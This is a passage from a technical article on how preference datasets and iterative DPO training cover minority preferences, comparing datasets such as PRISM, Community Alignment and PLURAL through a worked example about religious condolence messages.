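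Repeated tuning can also carry errors forward. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that when each tuned model becomes the next reference policy, a bias from noisy choices enters the next round's objective and may grow. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) observes that, in examples from the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, responses from iterative DPO tend to be longer and include excessive information. These examples show drift in style, so they are weak evidence about values.

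The main evidence that newly sampled responses can help fill the gap comes from Kim and colleagues, who prove that coverage improves as on-policy training proceeds. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the best policy, so its responses are more informative and the next estimate is better. In their experiments, on-policy DPO beat offline DPO and kept improving with each round, while some existing methods got worse.

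Kim and colleagues' theorem assumes that all choices follow one Bradley-Terry reward. If annotators disagree, the closest equivalent is the best policy for a pooled reward, and moving towards that policy can mean moving away from what a minority wants. This is how religious users' coverage ratio rose from 16 to 72. They also assume that the annotator's choices are exactly right, and note that otherwise the model will converge on whatever the annotator prefers. When the annotator is a model, the loop learns that model's preferences, however good its coverage is.

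The choice of reference policy explains much of the remaining disagreement. Kim and colleagues keep the original model as the reference and warn against replacing it. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, K rounds have the same effect as multiplying the reward by K, and the model eventually gives only the highest-scoring response. Xiong and colleagues also keep the original model in their iterative version of DPO, but some other developers do not. Keeping the original model prevents the repeated shrinking in the table, but not the initial drop from 4% to 0.9%.

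### What deliberate exploration adds

Exploration methods reward a model for trying responses whose value is still uncertain. One of them, XPO, which inspired the hybrid method of Bose and colleagues, adds a term to DPO's loss that lowers the probability of responses the reference policy has written. DPO's link between policy and reward shows why the extra term can favour rare responses. If π is the best policy for a reward r, then

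E[β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = E[r(y)] − V(r), with y drawn from π_ref

where V(r) is the highest value of the tuning objective J under that reward. The term makes the left side smaller. Among the rewards that fit the choices about equally well, it therefore favours one that promises a large improvement over the reference policy.

Suppose nobody has yet compared a religious condolence with a secular one, and β = 1. If religious answers are worth 4 more than secular ones, the best policy beats the reference policy by 0.99. If they are worth 4 less, the margin is only 0.12, because the reference policy already gives secular answers 96% of the time. The bonus favours the first possibility, so the model writes more religious answers until annotators' choices confirm or contradict that possibility.

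According to Bose and colleagues, XPO's shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons. This guarantee also assumes one Bradley-Terry reward. If the annotators in the loop example judged the new religious answers, their pooled choices would soon show that such answers lose 65% of the time, and the model would go back to writing secular ones before anyone learned which religious condolences religious users like. To serve those users, the developer would have to explore separately for their reward.

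Kim and colleagues propose a different hybrid, in which half of the pairs come from the current model and half from a fixed design that spreads responses across all features. This method doesn't have to wait for the model to produce rare responses. They prove that two rounds are enough, and that the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on the starting model's coverage.

If religiosity is the only feature, the design gives religious and secular answers equally often, so half of its pairs are informative. A batch of 10,000 pairs, half from the design and half sampled from the generator as usual, then contains about 2,884 informative pairs instead of 768. This works only if the developer knows the features in advance and can obtain any response the design calls for, including kinds that the generator never writes.

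The exploration method of Xiong and colleagues likewise assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Kim and colleagues note that the method needs at least about as many rounds of training as there are features. That would be impractical for a reward model with thousands of features, although simpler versions of the method work well in practice.

### The trade-off in practice

Comparing responses from the model being tuned lets developers test the answers it actually gives, including its current mistakes. Xiong and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model and reached a win rate of 34.79% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with their iterative method, ahead of ordinary DPO. However, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) observe in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that some earlier studies found online training important while others found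 offline methods sufficient. According to Song and colleagues, Tajwar's team concluded that training on both preferred and rejected responses works best when combined with fresh samples.

These benchmarks measure general quality, usually with a single model as judge. If a model stopped writing religious condolences, its scores would barely change, because most prompts have nothing to do with religion and the judge may not penalise their absence. A developer can therefore see scores rise steadily while the data becomes less useful for learning about some groups.

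PRISM's opening responses came from 21 models, but after the first turn, all the candidates came from whichever model the annotator had just preferred. This makes the conversation natural, but it also lets one early choice determine which model writes everything the annotator compares afterwards. In Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues used three responses from negatively correlated sampling and one ordinary response from the model in the opening turn, so annotators could compare the model's usual answer with answers it would seldom give.

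A developer can make a similar compromise across a whole batch. Suppose religious answers have fallen to 0.9%, as in the second batch of the loop, and the developer reserves 1,000 of 10,000 pairs to compare a religious answer with a secular one. The number of informative pairs rises from 179 to about 1,161, and nine-tenths of the pairs still compare the model's own responses. But the developer must already suspect that religion matters to some users and have a way to produce religious answers worth comparing.

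## Ways to widen the set of responses, and what each costs

A developer who wants to reserve comparisons for scarce kinds of response has to find out which kinds are scarce, and for which groups, before anyone can write them. Checking this is fairly cheap, but it is harder to produce responses that a group's members would recognise as their own. Each way of doing so costs money or reduces quality or accuracy.

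### Checking whether a dataset covers a group

The simplest measure is the share of candidate sets that contain at least one response of the kind a group prefers. Zhang and colleagues raised this share from 15% to 60% for traditional responses by prompting for diverse values. The measure needs only a judge that recognises that kind of response, but it counts a clumsy religious condolence the same as a good one. It also counts a set of four religious condolences as covered, although comparing them cannot show whether anyone prefers religious answers to secular ones.

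Counting informative pairs excludes those sets, but the count depends on how the developer turns choices into pairs. For example, a set might contain one religious condolence and three secular ones. If the developer pairs the winner with each loser, a user who picks the religious condolence produces three informative pairs, while a user who picks a secular condolence produces only one, although each made a single choice. Counting the sets that contain both kinds of response avoids this distortion.

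A pair that differs in religiosity can also differ in other traits. Suppose the generator's religious condolences are always more formal than its secular ones. The data then determines only the sum of the weights on religiosity and formality. Someone with a weight of 2 on religiosity and −1 on formality makes the same choices as someone who is indifferent to religion and has a weight of 1 on formality. A developer can check which other traits vary with religiosity across the pairs, but only for traits that someone has measured.

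Tie rates are useful where annotators can express a tie, but datasets that force a choice record none. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which was recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The researchers used a five-point threshold for ties when they ranked the models. If one group's scores are tied far more often than another's, the responses may not differ in anything the first group cares about. But people also give equal scores to responses that differ in ways they care about, for example when they like a warm secular condolence as much as a plain religious one.

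A slider can also show that someone found every response poor, which choosing only the best one would hide. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, similarly asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three responses separately. More than one answer may be acceptable. For example, some Malaysians asked when the country became independent may think of 1957, when Malaya did, and others of 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

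Three participants judged the responses to each of the 107 prompts. For 79% of prompts, two or more responses had majority support, meaning that at least two of the three participants accepted each one. Only one prompt had no response with majority support. Chua and colleagues conclude that picking a single winner hides other answers that people find valid. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting that share at random would also have given about 80% of prompts two or more responses with majority support. High acceptance is also weak evidence of coverage, because a religious user may accept a kind secular condolence even though they would have preferred a prayer.

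The most open-ended check is to let people write what they would have wanted, as Zhang and colleagues did in their pilot. This can reveal a kind of response that nobody had thought to count. But writing takes effort, so many people will skip it, and those who do write may leave out things they would have liked if they had seen them.

Varied responses still need these checks. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a diverse set of responses may include views that the relevant population does not hold, and that a narrow set can be right when people agree.

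### Where existing datasets get their responses

Three recent datasets for pluralistic alignment obtain their responses in quite different ways:

| Dataset | Who writes the responses | Whose preferences it records | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 21 models, up to four of them in the opening turn and one after that | 1,500 recruits born in 75 countries | 8,011 conversations |
| Community Alignment | One Llama model, which writes three diversified responses and one default in the opening turn | 3,603 annotators in five countries | 233,319 comparisons |
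| PLURAL | Three models, which argue for and against a survey respondent's position | 2,000 survey respondents in 20 countries | About 500,000 pairs |

PRISM used models from six providers. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, so that length would not sway people's ratings or tire the people giving them. The limit also leaves little room for a response to express a value. After the opening turn, one model wrote both responses, and their scores were closer than the scores of responses from different models. The opening turns are therefore the best place to look for differences in values.

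Community Alignment has more data on each person than PRISM, with a median of 67 comparisons per annotator against 19, which makes it easier to tell a stable preference from chance. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how different people respond to the same choice.

Zhang and colleagues report several recruitment problems. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69% of annotators were men. In France, half had at least some graduate education, and only 6.5% had no more than secondary schooling. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people whose age and gender mix roughly matches that of generative AI users in each country and whose ethnic mix roughly matches national figures, but they could not balance education as well.

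All annotators also had to know some English, even those who judged responses in Hindi or Portuguese. The instructions were in English, and annotators had to explain their choices in English so that the company collecting the data could check the quality of their work. Zhang and colleagues warn that the data may not represent places or populations where people speak no English. More varied responses cannot correct for this, because people who speak no English did not judge any of the responses.

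PLURAL avoids recruiting annotators by starting from a survey. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, used the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries. They released data for 100 respondents in each of 20 countries. For each respondent and each of 41 groups of survey questions, a model invented five situations in which that person might ask for advice. It also wrote a response that fits the person's answers and one that opposes them. A further step expanded both into full replies. (Five situations for each group of questions would give 410,000 pairs, somewhat fewer than the published total.)

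The two replies in every PLURAL pair therefore differ in values by design. But no respondent compared them. The survey answers determine which reply counts as preferred, so the data doesn't measure how much warmth or brevity a person would give up for a reply that shares their values.

PERSONA, a 2025 testbed by Louis Castricato and colleagues, replaces human respondents with invented people whose preferences a language model supplies. This makes it easy to produce feedback from many kinds of user, but the feedback is only as accurate as the model's representation of those users.

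### Adding more models

Adding models widens the set of responses only if some of them behave differently. Suppose a quarter of the responses come from a new model that gives religious answers 20% of the time, while the other models do so 4% of the time. The overall rate doubles to 8%, and the share of informative pairs rises from 7.7% to 14.7%. This gain is useful and takes little effort, but the developer has to find such a model. In the tuning experiments described earlier, responses from PRISM's 21 models did much less to make preferences learnable than diversified responses from a single model.

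The new model would also write more than 60% of the religious answers. If people dislike its style, the data will make them look less religious than they are. The developer can reduce this problem by having every model write both religious and non-religious answers, which requires prompting the models and not just sampling from them.

Base models, which have only been pretrained, may add more variety than extra chatbots would. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, cite earlier evidence that base models reflect values across countries better than tuned models do. They suggest that later training may remove differences present in the pretraining data. However, a base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so its responses usually need editing before people can compare them fairly with a chatbot's.

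### Asking for values or personas

A prompt can ask for diverse values in general, name a value dimension or describe a person. Asking for diverse values in general takes the least work and requires no theory of what people disagree about. But the model then determines which values appear, and 47% of the response sets that Zhang and colleagues examined from such prompts still had no response expressing survival values.

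Naming the dimension on which responses should differ gives the developer more control. Zhang and colleagues did this for their survey, then chose among the answers by hand, favouring sets whose answers were clearly distinct and equally plausible. Choosing by hand was feasible for 60 prompts, but for a dataset the size of Community Alignment, a model would have to choose, and it would make the errors that automated judges make.

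Descriptions of people can produce still more specific responses, but a short description may not tell the model much about that person's values. Agarwal and colleagues tested this for India. They built one dataset from PersonaHub, a collection of invented personas, and another from real survey answers. Both used the same models and the same two steps, and each had about 5,000 pairs. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset, had the tuned models answer 900 dilemmas, and compared the answers with India's scores in GLOBE, a study of cultural values among middle managers. Tuning on the persona dataset reduced the error by 7.0%, and tuning on the survey dataset reduced it by 18.1%. Tuning on all the Indian pairs reduced it by 27.7%.

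The experiment covers one country and one model, and managers may not represent the country. Still, it suggests that information about real people's answers is more useful than a model's guess about what someone of a given background believes.

PLURAL also shows that training on contrasting responses does not guarantee varied models. Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to tune a separate model for each of five countries, and the differences between the models were only 18% as large as the differences between the countries' GLOBE scores. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies preserved 30% of the differences between countries, which means that much of the loss comes from the training method. Developers therefore cannot conclude from similar models that the data lacked variety.

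### When the added response is a stereotype

Mentioning a group in the prompt can lead the model to write what it associates with that group. A condolence "for a religious person" may quote scripture at length when most religious users would prefer a single sentence about prayer. If those users reject it, their rejection will look like evidence that they do not want religion in a condolence.

Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 of their situations by hand. All but one matched the respondent's survey answers, though with a sample this small the true failure rate could be as high as one in ten. They also found a Malaysian scenario with Western names, and one about a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. Respondents from the same country differed from one another about as much in the synthetic data as in the survey, which is evidence that the data doesn't reduce each country to a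 single stereotype. But these checks compare the data with the survey, so they don't show whether respondents would have preferred the replies written for them.

The test with people has a similar gap. The researchers recruited 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan and asked which of two responses was more typical of values in their country. Evaluators picked the PLURAL-tuned model's response over the original model's about 66% of the time. They picked it over the response from a model tuned on Community Alignment 57% of the time, which is too close to half to be conclusive. A stereotyped response could do well on this question because it asks what is typical. One Japanese evaluator wrote that the country values harmony but that they personally care more about individual expression. The researchers also asked which response matched evaluators' own values, but they do not report the results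 because the sample was too small to represent a country.

A stronger check would be to ask members of the group whether they would want to receive the response. This would require several members from each group, since a response that suits one religious user may offend another.

### When the added response loses on quality

Responses that a model rarely writes are often less polished than its defaults. People may then reject them for reasons unrelated to values. Suppose religious users value a religious condolence 2 more than a secular one and secular users value it 2 less, but the religious one is also worse written:

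| Loss of reward from worse writing | Religious users who pick the religious answer | Secular users who pick it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.7% |

With a loss of 2, religious users look indifferent to religion. With a loss of 3, they seem to prefer secular answers, and a separate reward model for the group would learn that false preference. Both false conclusions come from informative pairs, so adding more of the same pairs only makes the developer more confident in the conclusions.

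The comparison between groups is more reliable. The gap between the two groups' log odds is 4 in every row, because both groups see the same badly written response. A developer can therefore learn that the groups disagree about religion even when the data misrepresents what each group wants. Recovering each group's own preference also requires annotators to compare well and badly written responses of the same kind, so that the reward model can estimate the effect of writing quality separately.

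The default response in Community Alignment's opening turn has the same problem, since people may choose it only because it is better written than the diversified responses.

### Generating in other languages

The Hindi responses that leaned towards traditional and survival values suggest that generating an answer in one language and translating it into another could also widen the set. Zhang and colleagues consider this method promising but did not test it. It doesn't require describing a group, so it may avoid some stereotypes a persona prompt would introduce.

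The evidence for this method is limited so far, since the shift appeared only in Hindi and only in some models. Agarwal and colleagues wrote all of PLURAL in English so that differences between replies would reflect values and not language. They also cite their earlier finding that models built for particular regions can be fluent in the local language and still reflect American values.

Translation can blur the difference the developer wants or leave awkward wording that people rate lower. The values in a response may also not fit the audience. A religious condolence that a model writes in Hindi may draw on Hindu ideas, so a developer would learn little from it about what bereaved Christians in the United States prefer. Users who speak the language can compare the responses without translation, and 66% of Community Alignment's comparisons are in languages other than English.

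### Letting group members write

Members of a group can write responses that no model would write and no developer would think to request. In the pilot by Zhang and colleagues, participants could also vote on one another's written answers, which helps separate the group's preferences from those of one articulate member.

The main cost of having people write answers is their pay. The company that recruited annotators for Community Alignment paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. If writing an answer takes five minutes, each one costs $2.33 to $7.50 at those rates, while a model's answer costs almost nothing. A developer can spread this cost by showing each answer to many annotators. With ten annotators per prompt, as for the shared prompts in Community Alignment, one written answer adds 23 to 75 cents to the cost of each annotator's choice.

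People's answers will also look different from a model's, perhaps shorter and less tidy, and annotators may guess that a person wrote them. A model can rewrite each answer in its usual style while keeping the position, much as PLURAL's expansion step does. Someone then has to check that the rewrite kept what made the answer distinctive.

This method is most useful for preferences that are missing from the developer's list. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed relevant values because their prepared responses covered only four dimensions. They also told the model that drafted prompts for Community Alignment to avoid topics such as emotional health, politics and human rights. A prompt like "I'm struggling with a loss" could easily fall under that exclusion, although annotators could still raise the subject in their own prompts.

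PLURAL has a related gap because Agarwal and colleagues kept survey questions about how people ought to behave but removed those about personal belief or practice, including belief in God and attendance at religious services. This rule is reasonable for a dataset about advice, but two respondents who differ mainly in their faith may end up with similar data, even though the two responses in each pair differ strongly.

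Written comments are a cheaper way to find such gaps. PRISM asked participants after each conversation what an ideal one would have been like and what was missing. Their answers averaged 29 words. Community Alignment has explanations for 44% of its comparisons. A developer who read a complaint that none of the condolences mentioned God would know to add some that do, but not which religious condolence people like best.

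### Selecting pairs on which groups may disagree

A developer can also generate many more responses than annotators will see and choose which pairs to show them. If 4% of responses are religious, 50 independent responses have an 87% chance of including at least one religious answer. A model then predicts which response in each pair each group would choose, and annotators judge the pairs on which the predictions differ most. This uses more computing and less of the annotators' time, and the model that writes the responses is still not told to represent anybody.

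However, the selection depends on the model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that two groups agree about condolences, it will skip the pairs that could reveal their disagreement. Showing some pairs at random guards against this, but means showing fewer informative pairs. Selection also changes how often each kind of response appears, so a single reward fitted to everyone's choices may rank responses differently. Weighting can limit the effect of near-duplicates, but as shown earlier, it does not make the mix of responses neutral.

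Selection doesn't help when no response in the pool has the missing value. Online exploration can extend the pool over several rounds, while writing a response with that value, or prompting a model for one, supplies it immediately.

### Choosing whom to ask

A developer can also keep the same responses and focus a limited budget on the people whose preferences are hardest to predict. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls its method for this Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition. The method starts from a fixed list of comparisons, each with a user profile, a prompt and two responses. A small model predicts every choice, and the developer can replace some of the predictions with real answers.

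The method scores each comparison by how wrong the small model is likely to be:

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

Here p is the small model's probability that the person picks the first response, and μ is the average probability from three stronger models. The score is 0.73 when p is 10% and μ is 90%, and 0.09 when both are 90%. The method then gives more weight to people whose preferences the data currently represents worst, and to any group the developer names as a priority. It repeatedly picks the comparison with the largest weighted gain until the budget runs out.

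Ding and colleagues tested the method on synthetic preferences for profiles from four regions. A model tuned only on predicted choices was worse at predicting people's choices than one tuned only on the dataset's own labels. Replacing 20% of the predictions with those labels closed 75–86% of that gap, while the best competing method closed 50–59%.

No one answered questions during this selection, because the researchers revealed labels already in the dataset. The gap is also small. The method led its best competitor by only 0.30 to 0.52 percentage points of predictive accuracy, measured by squared error, which implies that the whole gap was roughly one to three points. In a small test, 13 people ranked the tuned models' written answers by how well they suited a profile. The new method and the model with all the labels had about the same average rank, but the model with all the labels came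 first more often, 38% of the time against 27%.

For a group with poor coverage, the greater problem is that the two responses in each comparison are fixed. Suppose a religious user chooses between two equally good secular condolences. Every model should predict 50%, which gives a score of 0.25, well above the 0.09 for a choice that the models can predict. The method may therefore spend money on this comparison. It then counts the answer as perfect information about the user, even though the answer is random and gives no information about religion.

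Kirk and colleagues provide evidence from real ratings that the choice of raters matters. They drew repeated samples from PRISM's American participants, chose the model each sample rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited others. Small samples were more likely to lead to a poor choice. Compared with representative samples of 100, samples of 100 white participants tended to lead to models that suited the whole population better but non-white participants worse.

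Participants who saw the most popular model among the opening responses picked it only 45% of the time, so even that model left many people unsatisfied. A better sample of participants could not have improved the 21 models on offer.

### Whether every preference should be learnable

Wider coverage makes it possible to learn preferences that a developer may not want to serve. If a survey respondent thought that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to jobs than women, PLURAL includes replies that argue for that view and marks them as preferred. Agarwal and colleagues defend this as a faithful record of people's values and leave decisions about its use to others. In their experiments, tuning barely moved the models' answers on gender equality towards the countries' scores. They suggest that the models' existing safety training may limit such changes.

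Zhang and colleagues want models to be able to represent diverse preferences, as a step towards pluralistic alignment. They do not recommend steering models to every preference, and they cite proposals for personalisation within limits. On this view, a developer should know what people want before deciding what to provide.

There is a good argument for measuring preferences before deciding which to refuse. A developer who has measured a preference can refuse it openly and give a reason. Leaving a view out of the responses is also a decision, but nobody has to defend it if there is no data showing that anyone held the view. Current models produce a narrow range of responses mostly by accident, and this excludes harmless preferences, such as one for a religious condolence, along with harmful ones.

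Kirk and colleagues raise the opposing concern that some feedback may not be a legitimate guide to how models should behave. People may want things that evidence suggests are bad for them, such as a model that seems human, or things that conflict with other people's interests. Someone has to decide which feedback is legitimate, and Kirk and colleagues warn that preferences taken out of context can reinforce the biases of those in power. They recommend being open about individual disagreements before combining people's preferences.

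The disagreement is partly about whether developers can learn a preference without acting on it. With a separate reward model, they can inspect what it has learned and set limits before tuning the language model. DPO has no separate reward model, so developers who use it have to remove unwanted comparisons before training or keep them only for measurement. Publishing the data weakens this control, since anyone can then train on it.

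The case for including a wider range of responses is strong for most everyday preferences, because giving one user the kind of condolence message they prefer doesn't harm other users. The case is much weaker for responses that argue against other people's rights. A survey can measure how many people hold such views without producing thousands of persuasive examples for a model to imitate.
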